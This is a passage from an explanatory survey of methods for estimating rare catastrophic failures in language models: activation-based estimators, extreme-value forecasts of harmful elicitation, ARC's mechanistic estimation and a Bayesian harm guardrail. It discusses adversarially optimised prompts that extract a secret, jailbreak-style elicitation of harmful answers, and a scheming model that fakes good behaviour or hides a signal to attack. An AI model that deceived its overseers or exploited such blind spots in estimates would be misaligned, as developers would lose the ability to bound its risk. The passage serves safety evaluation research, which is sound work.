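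QLD does not correspond to any red-teaming method. Its synthetic activations can produce the target even when none of the 65,536 real inputs did, so it can provide a nonzero estimate for training to reduce. This is a reason to keep working on QLD despite its larger errors, although Wu and Hilton did not test whether training a model this way makes it safer.

They also acknowledge that developers could filter out a single bad token, whereas the harms that worry them involve long outputs or actions in the world. The definition extends to such cases. For example, "the model writes buggy code" becomes a precise event if another model reads the code and answers whether it contains bugs.

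### A correction that used the answers

Many of the estimates in this experiment were exactly zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss on all tokens except the one being tested. The constant b turns zeros into small positive numbers, while a and c can correct a consistent bias.

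Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that choosing these constants requires true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The corrected scores measure how informative the estimates are to someone who can recalibrate them, which is relevant to using them as a training target. But a bound depends on how the raw estimates relate to the true probabilities, which the corrected scores don't measure.

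To compare raw estimates, Parulekar and Liu devised a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. The factor in front makes the loss for an error of a given ratio about the same for common and rare events. α determines how much larger the loss is for an underestimate than for an overestimate of the same ratio. The two losses are equal when α is 1.5, and the formula reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss when α is 2 and ε is zero. With ε set to zero, a tenfold error gives the following losses.

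| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 284 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest a value between 3 and 6 for an audit of catastrophic risk. At a value of 4, the penalty for the underestimate is about 1,750 times the penalty for the overestimate.

Without the correction, importance sampling performed worst instead of best. With α at 1.5, the average loss on the four-layer model was 380 for the random walk, 707 for the method that treats positions separately, and 47 for QLD. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the QLD code, which improved its results.

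### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu also proposed an estimator based on adaptive multilevel splitting. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and keeps roughly the 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, changes the copies at random without letting any fall below that group's threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each round keeps 40%, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

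The random moves follow an assumed distribution of activations. The method therefore estimates how often the target appears under that distribution, which may differ from its frequency under D. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

The assumed shape of the distribution's tail can greatly affect the estimates. In a small test with 12 targets on hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu found that assuming a bell curve made 92% of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. With their standard choice, which gives extreme values more probability, 8% of the estimates were that low, and with an even heavier tail, none were. They could measure these errors because they had the true probabilities.

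### When a biased estimator is safer

Which estimator did better depended on the cost of underestimating. These are the average losses, again without any correction.

| Model | QLD, equal costs (α = 1.5) | Splitting, equal costs | QLD, costlier underestimates (α = 2) | Splitting, costlier underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
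| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting's estimates centre more closely on the true values, but some are far too low. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest targets, which helps its score when underestimates are heavily penalised.

A developer deciding whether to release a model might sensibly prefer a biased estimator to an unbiased one. Suppose the developer releases only models with an estimated failure probability below one in a million. Estimator A is right on average but can be up to 100 times too high or too low, while estimator B is always between 10 and 100 times too high. If a model's true failure probability is one in 100,000, A's estimate could be as low as one in 10 million, and the developer would release the model. B's estimate would be at least one in 10,000, so the developer would not. However, using B would also prevent the release of a model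 with a true probability of one in 5 million, which is below the threshold.

An unbiased estimator can be almost useless for this decision. Plain sampling is unbiased, but if the true probability is one in a billion, 65,536 runs give an estimate of zero 99.993% of the time. Otherwise, the estimate is at least one in 65,536, about 15,000 times the true probability. These errors would cancel over endless repetitions, but that doesn't help a developer who makes the decision once.

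Estimator B gives a valid upper bound because it never falls below the true probability. QLD has no such guarantee. On hexadecimal inputs to the four-layer model, its average loss with α = 2 was about 6,750. Overestimates can't cause losses that large, so at least one estimate must have been more than 6,700 times too low. Parulekar and Liu describe their own method's estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

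Even the reference values in this test are uncertain. An output with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model with equal compute, although it kept its advantage when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining targets.

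### Forecasting from a thousand queries

Developers usually set chatbots to generate words partly at random, so the same query can produce many refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for a small set of test queries and forecast the highest probability among many more queries of the same kind.

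The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many different distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows approximately one of three standard forms, one of which is the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores have a tail of the Gumbel type. Then

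ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above e^(−20), about two in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a probability above e^(−10), about one in 22,000. If the exponent keeps halving, one query in 10,000 should exceed e^(−5), or 0.7%, and one in 100,000 should exceed e^(−2.5), or 8%. A test can therefore indicate a serious risk at larger scale even if its worst queries almost never succeeded.

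Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models from Anthropic, using generated queries that sought information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

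The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. They therefore lean towards caution, but they fall below the true value too often to be valid upper bounds.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer would show the behaviour if the model answered each of up to 500,000 queries once. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The researchers never extrapolated by more than about a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to the billions that a popular chatbot receives each day would extend the same line by a factor of more than a million.

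### Measuring rare answers directly

For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate in a single run. A harmful answer can take many other forms, and estimating their combined probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed by applying importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. They altered a model's activations to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and used density ratios to work out how often the original model would give them. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, which is 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

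Their results show why a single answer per query is a weak test. They put 313 harmful questions to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

Harmless changes of wording also had a large effect on the estimates. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the estimate for one paraphrase was 19%. An estimate that is accurate for one query may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

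Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased questions to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so both groups contained versions of the same question, and forecasting the risk for a new kind of question would be a harder test.

Liu and colleagues address the same sampling problem by dropping partial answers that are likely to end up ordinary and drawing more samples from beginnings that are likely to lead to rare answers. Their method doesn't require altering the model. Dorman and colleagues also work on this problem. Their paper, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), provides general tools for estimating how often rare answers occur and for studying what they have in common. They describe the field as still at an early stage.

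### When the test lacks a kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They suggest drawing the test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

The forecast can fail even if the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast also depends on the straight line continuing into the untested region and on the test including the kinds of query that cause the worst results. In their example, a game where a model must keep a password secret, about 0.3% of the prompts are attacks optimised by computer against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, so a line fitted to it describes only the milder prompts. A deployment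 set of 891 usually contains at least one.

Forecasts also seem to underestimate the worst case on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, whereas Jones and colleagues found that forecasts were too low only 34% of the time with generated queries. The difference suggests that a tendency to overestimate on one set of queries may not carry over to another.

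Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of leaking the password also fell. An earlier version of the training cut the error from 2.9 to 0.33, but it did so partly by making the model more dangerous, with the highest leak probability rising from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

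They prevented this mainly by blocking any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk score. They also checked whether training had simply moved the leaks to later in the reply, which the score would have missed because it covered only the first token. In one check, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none.

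### Expected failures and the worst possible query

Jones and colleagues forecast "worst-query risk", the highest elicitation probability among n randomly drawn queries. A worst-case bound would have to cover the highest probability among all possible queries.

If a forecast correctly puts the average elicitation probability over the query distribution D at one in 10 million, then 10 million queries from D will produce one failure on average. A query that triggers the behaviour every time could still exist if its probability under D is at most one in 10 million. Almost any specific prompt of more than a few words is rarer than that, so the forecast rules out hardly any individual query as one that always triggers the behaviour.

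A limit on the density ratio between future queries and D would still bound the expected number of failures, but the test data can't establish such a limit. A forecast of the highest risk can also be wrong when the two distributions differ only slightly. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in the score that one query in n exceeds. An attacker who finds one query that always causes a failure can cause about a million failures by sending it a million times, even if the model's forecast for ordinary users was correct.

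## Estimating behaviour from a network's structure

All the estimators in those experiments ran a model on sampled inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to work out a failure probability mainly from the model's weights, which it calls mechanistic estimation and earlier called heuristic estimation. A number derived from the model itself would mean more than a score that happened to decrease during training. But the reasoning has gaps, which ARC fills with assumptions.

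### Multiplying rare conditions

The most important assumption is the presumption of independence. Unless there is a known reason for two events to be related, the estimator treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities. For ARC's detector with three one-in-a-million conditions, this gives 10^(−18).

The three rates alone establish only that the true probability is between zero and one in a million, because the conditions can't all hold more often than any one of them does. Assuming independence gives an estimate a trillion times below the top of that range. ARC's example justifies the assumption by supposing that somebody has analysed the model, the detector and the inputs and found the conditions to be independent, apart from small random variation.

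No such analysis supports Matolcsi's example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts. Assuming the three properties were independent gave a probability of 8 in a trillion that a prompt would have all three. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The properties are probably related, since someone who writes one kind of bad prompt may well write the others. But this relation comes from how people behave, and studying the model's weights may not reveal it.

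Independence can also fail inside a network. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair coin flips, and a circuit outputs 1 if both x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 1. Each condition holds with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the conditions share x₂ and only three coins have to come up 1.

In another example from the Alignment Research Center, the connection is harder to see. The first layer of a network computes a complicated function h(x) that equals 1 for half of all inputs. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time treats the results as independent and estimates a probability of 1/2 that the network outputs 1. If a network made twenty such comparisons, each with a different function, and output 1 only if every pair agreed, the estimate would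 be about one in a million, even though the network would still output 1 on every input.

### A probability for a fixed formula

One way to give an estimate meaning is to treat the object as a random member of some class. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with logical formulas like the one with five variables and three clauses. Each clause lists three variables, some of them negated, and fails only if all three have the wrong value.

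Suppose someone draws a formula with C clauses at random, including which variables to negate. Any given setting of the variables then satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, independently of the other clauses. So the share of settings that satisfy the whole formula, averaged over all possible formulas, is exactly (7/8)^C. For 100 clauses this is about 1.6 in a million. For a single formula, multiplying the clause probabilities gives only a rough estimate of that share.

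Suppose somebody chose the formula so that x₁ appears unnegated in all 100 clauses. Setting x₁ to true satisfies every clause, so at least half of all settings satisfy the formula, and the estimate is more than 300,000 times too low. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the estimate, but they would have to stop treating the formula as random. ARC accepts that, likewise, treating a trained neural network as random would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe.

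Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, extends the idea of a smart gambler's best guess from probabilities to correlations. Two facts are subjectively uncorrelated if learning one wouldn't change the gambler's guess about the other. The winner of the next election and the trillionth digit of π are clearly uncorrelated in this sense. P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP, two conjectures about the limits of computation, might be positively correlated, because evidence for one could make the other more believable.

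Winer shows how an estimator can use this. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. We check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50% and treats different numbers as uncorrelated, so the 1,000 checks don't change its estimate for the rest. The 20 extra cases raise its overall estimate by only about 20 in a billion.

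The mechanistic answer is much better here, but only because the presumption holds for these numbers. Nobody had proved it in general when Winer wrote, though he noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis implies that the gap between the even and odd counts grows roughly as slowly as it would for coin flips.

### Estimates that belong to no distribution

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks its estimates might not be probabilities under any distribution. It reached this view by considering a program with N inputs that is equally likely to be safe or to fail on exactly one input, for which 1/(2N) is a sensible estimate of the failure rate.

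Every pattern of activations in a real network comes from some input. If an estimator assigns probability only to such patterns, its answer is the exact failure probability under some input distribution. That answer can be above zero only if a failing input exists. Since nobody can tell whether one exists, the estimator generally has to return zero and cannot reach 1/(2N).

An estimator that also allows impossible patterns can return 1/(2N), but it would fail on some networks. For example, a network might check whether its own activations are consistent. These checks always pass on real inputs, but some would fail on the estimator's impossible patterns, so the estimate could be unrelated to what the network does. ARC tentatively proposes tracking summaries such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any single distribution could have produced them all.

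The numbers can still be useful as bounds, because an upper bound only has to be at least as large as the true probability and need not itself be a probability under any distribution.

### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted the matching sampling principle as a standard for judging its estimators. The principle is a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time.

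In the Alignment Research Center's formal version, M is a network with its catastrophe detector attached, and θ stands for its weights. M receives a context c and an input x, both strings of random bits. The estimator G receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation π, which describes the network's structure and is at most about as long as the weights. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and every set of weights an explanation π, that meet three conditions for every ε:

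- G takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, G can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its estimate must be at least as accurate, on average, as the mean of 10,000 samples.

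ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a rough argument gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, because it still uses 0 for the untested inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can return 1.

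The context prevents π from simply containing the right answer, because a long enough context allows far too many answers to list. π therefore has to describe structure that helps in typical contexts. The drawback is that the error condition only averages over random contexts. ARC says that accuracy in every context is "too much to ask for", because a context could encode any computer program, and G would have to estimate that program's output with no explanation of how it works.

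An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle adds an algorithm that tracks the network's training and builds π as it proceeds, taking about as long as the training itself. This version's error condition averages over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts.

### What the error condition allows

For rare failures, the error condition can be very easy to meet. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion in every context, and the estimator has time for 10,000 runs. An output that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), here about 10^(−9). The permitted squared error is therefore 10^(−4) × 10^(−9) = 10^(−13). An estimator that always returns zero meets the condition, because its squared error is 10^(−18).

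An estimate of zero stops being good enough once the estimator has time for about a billion runs, but by then ordinary sampling would be finding failures too. So ARC has to beat sampling to detect rare catastrophes. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. This is a hope, which the inequality doesn't imply.

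An estimator can also meet the limit on average squared error while missing a disaster in one context. Suppose the detector raises false alarms on 1% of inputs in nearly every context, which gives a variance of about 0.01. With time for 10,000 runs, the permitted average squared error is about one in a million. An estimator could be exact except in one context in two million, where the model fails on every input and the estimate is zero. Its average squared error would be one in two million, which is within the limit.

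Random contexts would almost never include that one, but an attacker would look for it, and ARC's training scheme relies on an attacker who chooses the input distribution. In 2026 an ARC researcher acknowledged that a deliberately chosen question may need extra explanation, about as long as the question itself. The attacker's search might provide that explanation if the explaining algorithm had access to the search as well as the training.

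### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They drew the weights at random from a bell curve and estimated each network's average output over inputs also drawn from a bell curve.

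Cumulant propagation describes the activations in each layer by summary numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them.

For example, a neuron in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs, and the sum follows a bell curve exactly. If the variance is 2 and the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 1/√π, or about 0.56. Neurons in the next layer add up many such outputs. The method calculates the averages and covariances of these new sums from the weights, without running any inputs through the network. Since the new sums are only roughly bell-shaped, it uses higher cumulants to correct for this.

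Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently large width n, their best algorithm reaches a given average squared error about n times faster than sampling. The proof requires the error tolerance ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. It also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its sum. The neurons in their main experiments replace negative values with zero, which isn't a polynomial operation, so the proof doesn't cover those networks, though they believe it can be extended.

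The networks in those experiments were 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling to reach the same error, and with four layers they needed 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

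A public contest confirmed that depth is a problem. ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, offered prizes for estimating, by any method, the average outputs of random networks within a fixed amount of arithmetic. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for the second phase, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

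Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. The change reduced L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which would lower this bound by a factor of 512 when K = 3.

### Rare events and training in random networks

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events. They changed the last step of a network so that it output 1 if the final sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They then compared the third-order version of their algorithm with about 5,700 random samples, which take a similar amount of arithmetic. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million, the algorithm's typical error was below 30%. It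 outperformed every method they compared it with until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,700.

This is much better than the activation-based estimators' results on small trained transformers. But the 30% is an average over many random networks and doesn't limit how far the estimate for any one network can fall below the true value.

In a small training experiment, the researchers used their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. The researchers suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as training made the weights less random.

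The result does not cover inputs drawn from real data, networks designed by an adversary or, most importantly, trained networks. The Alignment Research Center explains that cumulant propagation tracks the simplest departures from a bell curve, while in a trained network some particular complicated departures may matter much more. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, and the inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, but nobody has worked out that step yet.

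ARC's other successes are also on random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on random logical formulas and on some problems in geometry and algebra. The trained networks ARC works with are still tiny. The models in its *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC presents them as challenging test cases.

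### Surprises that have reasons

ARC's hope of applying its methods to trained networks depends on the no-coincidence principle. This principle is a conjecture that whenever a mathematical object behaves in a way that would be very unlikely under a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason that can be stated fairly briefly.

Prime numbers show how the presumption of independence can fail badly and be corrected by a single additional fact. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If neighbouring numbers were independent, about one pair of neighbours in 430 would both be prime, and there would be infinitely many such pairs. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even.

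Matolcsi finds the principle dubious, though at least somewhat plausible for mathematics. He is more worried about the formal language that ARC would need to write such reasons down. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without creating such a language, and he thinks that creating one would be revolutionary.

The Alignment Research Center currently guesses that explanations should be compressed descriptions. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed can recreate AlphaZero, a network that learned by playing against itself. That program would take a very long time to run, so the explanation might also include longer programs that produce the same network faster.

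Even if the principle is true, it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the explanation. An estimator with an incomplete explanation still returns a number, and a reader can't tell from that number what is missing.

### Knowing as much as the model

If NP-hard problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, no estimator can be accurate for every program in a reasonable time. A random setting of a Boolean formula's n variables satisfies the formula with probability 0 if it has no solution, and with probability at least 1/2^n if it has one. An estimator that was always within a factor of 1,000 of the true probability would therefore return zero exactly when the formula has no solution. It could be used to determine whether any given formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem.

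The same argument rules out a fast method for producing upper bounds that are always valid and always within a factor of 1,000. It still allows bounds that are always valid but sometimes far too high, and a worst-case guarantee could use those.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that take into account everything the model has learned, or everything that the training process used to produce it, rather than estimates that are accurate for every program. Its example is a system that acts catastrophically whenever its input is a solution to a particular formula F. If F is random, it is reasonable to treat it as random. If training selected F because it has many solutions, the training process contained the information needed for a better estimate, and a second process of about the same size could have recorded that information.

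ARC wants to record this information during training because it may be impossible to recover later. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer learns anything from the code except what the program does. If a finished model's weights were obfuscated in this way, studying them would be hopeless. But if the model learned during training that some chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the explanation would record this too, and the estimator could use that fact when the model recommended the chemical.

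Matolcsi spent more than a year at ARC and still couldn't say what it means to know as much as the model does. On one reading, the knowledge consists of implicit probabilities that training built into the weights. He couldn't explain what those would be for a question like how often ChatGPT ends a story with a threat. On another reading, the knowledge is a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its signal to attack is, which we want to extract. He thinks this makes sense, but it brings back the older, unsolved problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. The information would also lie in the one moment when the model makes its plan, so modelling a whole distribution of inputs wouldn't obviously help.

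ARC's standard also suits deliberate harm better than accidents. A model needs some information about how to cause a catastrophe in order to plan one, but it may cause one by mistake without any such information, and an estimator with the same information as the model would then miss it too.

### Regularities in the data

Some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. Matolcsi's example is that GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American politics, so an estimator has to accept the pattern as a brute fact about the training data. But an estimator that accepts too many patterns this way becomes useless, because "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" is also a pattern in the data, and a deceptive model could produce it.

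In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that the line between what ARC must explain and what it can accept without explanation is now clearer. ARC intends to explain everything that is purely computational, such as how much losing its queen reduces a model's chance of winning at chess. It would accept without explanation only facts about outside data, and would prefer the simplest ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact.

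Winer defends learning such facts from samples by arguing that nobody has optimised nature to fool us, though someone could have tampered with the data. This is a good reason to treat the data and the model differently. But it doesn't help much with Matolcsi's three prompt properties, because even data nobody has tampered with can be too scarce to show how often all three occur together. Real traffic also isn't entirely like nature, because some people choose prompts to break a model's safety training.

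The Alignment Research Center's example of combining data with mechanistic estimation assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average. The estimator uses samples to find the average and calculates the rest, which is a more efficient use of the samples than running each one through the network. For rare events, however, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve far from its centre, where there are few samples to check it.

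### Good averages and proofs

An estimator that is right on average can bound the share of models that fail much more often than estimated. Suppose that among all the models for which an estimator returns q, the true failure probabilities average q. Since probabilities can't be negative, at most one of these models in k can have a failure probability of kq or more. This holds even if the estimate is wrong for every individual model. If the estimate is 10^(−12), for example, at most one model in a million fails more often than once in a million inputs.

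But it holds only for a model picked at random from that group. Suppose developers produce a million models with the same estimate and release the most capable one. If the hidden failure comes with greater capability, they may release the one bad model in the million. The same problem arises with the formula that has x₁ in every clause, because someone selected it for a property that the average ignores.

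The version of ARC's principle for trained networks partly addresses this, because it averages over runs of the actual training algorithm and so includes whatever that algorithm selects for. Under the principle, a given training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm. But ARC wants to train models against the estimate, which depends on the explanation, so the training algorithm would depend on the explaining algorithm too. The principle as stated leaves open whether a suitable pair exists.

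A proof that a particular model's failure probability is below 10^(−12) would avoid these problems. It would hold no matter how the developers found the model, and other people could check it. The explanations proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) don't have to be checkable. ARC describes a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can output this fact but not a short proof of it, so the estimator has to use it without checking it. Making explanations checkable would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

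Tight bounds are hard to prove. For the three one-in-a-million conditions, the rates alone are enough to prove a bound of only 10^(−6), and proving a bound of 10^(−18) also requires a proof that the conditions are independent. A worst-case guarantee could rest on a weaker proof, such as one showing that the estimate is never more than a million times too low for any model the training could produce. The matching sampling principle doesn't provide this, because it limits only the average squared error, which counts underestimates and overestimates equally.

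## A guardrail that trusts the most pessimistic plausible theory

A limit on average error doesn't help if the largest errors occur where a catastrophe is most likely. A more cautious approach is to keep several theories of how the world works and act on the most pessimistic one that the evidence hasn't ruled out. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if it is too likely to cause harm. The guardrail evaluates only the likely effects of the action, not the AI system's weights.

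They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members see almost no risk in an action and the tenth sees a 50% chance of harm. The average is about 5%, a tenth of the true risk if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's.

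### Theories, weights and the blocking rule

Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail gives them weights. A theory here describes the world by giving a probability to every sequence of observations and, for any proposed action, a probability of harm. The guardrail starts with a possibly infinite list of theories and a prior weight for each, with the weights adding up to 1. After each observation, it multiplies every theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights.

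The designer chooses a cut-off α and a limit C on the probability of harm. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm under any of the kept theories is above C.

Suppose four theories have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 5%. The guardrail keeps the first three and drops the last. If an action has a 20% chance of causing harm under the third theory and no chance under the others, the weighted average is 1.8%. With C at 5%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, but this one blocks it because it uses the 20% figure.

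### Independent observations

A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the list contains the true theory with positive prior weight, and that no two theories describe the same distribution. The true theory's weight then tends to 1 with probability 1, so from some point on it outweighs every other theory.

After that point, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product of posterior weight w and harm probability h. Mark this theory's values with a 1 and the true theory's with a star. Then

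w₁h₁ ≥ w\*h\* and w₁ ≤ w\*, so h₁ ≥ h\*.

The chosen theory's harm probability is therefore at least as high as the true one.

The theorem doesn't establish when that point arrives, and the rule can fail before then. If the true theory has a weight of 10% and a harm probability of 50%, the product is 5%. A rival with a weight of 80% and a harm probability of 10% has a product of 8%, so the guardrail would use 10% when the true probability is 50%. An AI agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

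### Why the true theory keeps some weight

For dependent observations, Bengio and colleagues show only that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose nearly all its initial probability. They no longer need it to become the most probable theory.

Let w be the true theory's current weight and P\*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z. Let m(z) be the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give to z. By Bayes' rule the new weight is w · P\*(z)/m(z), so its reciprocal is

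1/w′ = (1/w) · m(z)/P\*(z).

Since the true theory generates the data, z occurs with probability P\*(z). The expected value of the new reciprocal is therefore

sum over z of P\*(z) · (1/w) · m(z)/P\*(z) = (1/w) · sum over z of m(z) ≤ 1/w.

P\*(z) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1. So the reciprocal of the true theory's weight never rises on average.

For example, the true theory might be that a coin is fair, and its only rival that the coin always lands heads. If each theory starts with weight 1/2, the reciprocal of the true theory's weight is 2. Heads lowers that weight to 1/3 and raises the reciprocal to 3. Tails refutes the rival and lowers the reciprocal to 1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected reciprocal after the flip is still 2.

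The last step of the argument uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If a share had more than a 1% chance of someday reaching 100 times its current price, people could expect to profit by buying it and waiting, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. Setting k = 1/δ gives the central result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

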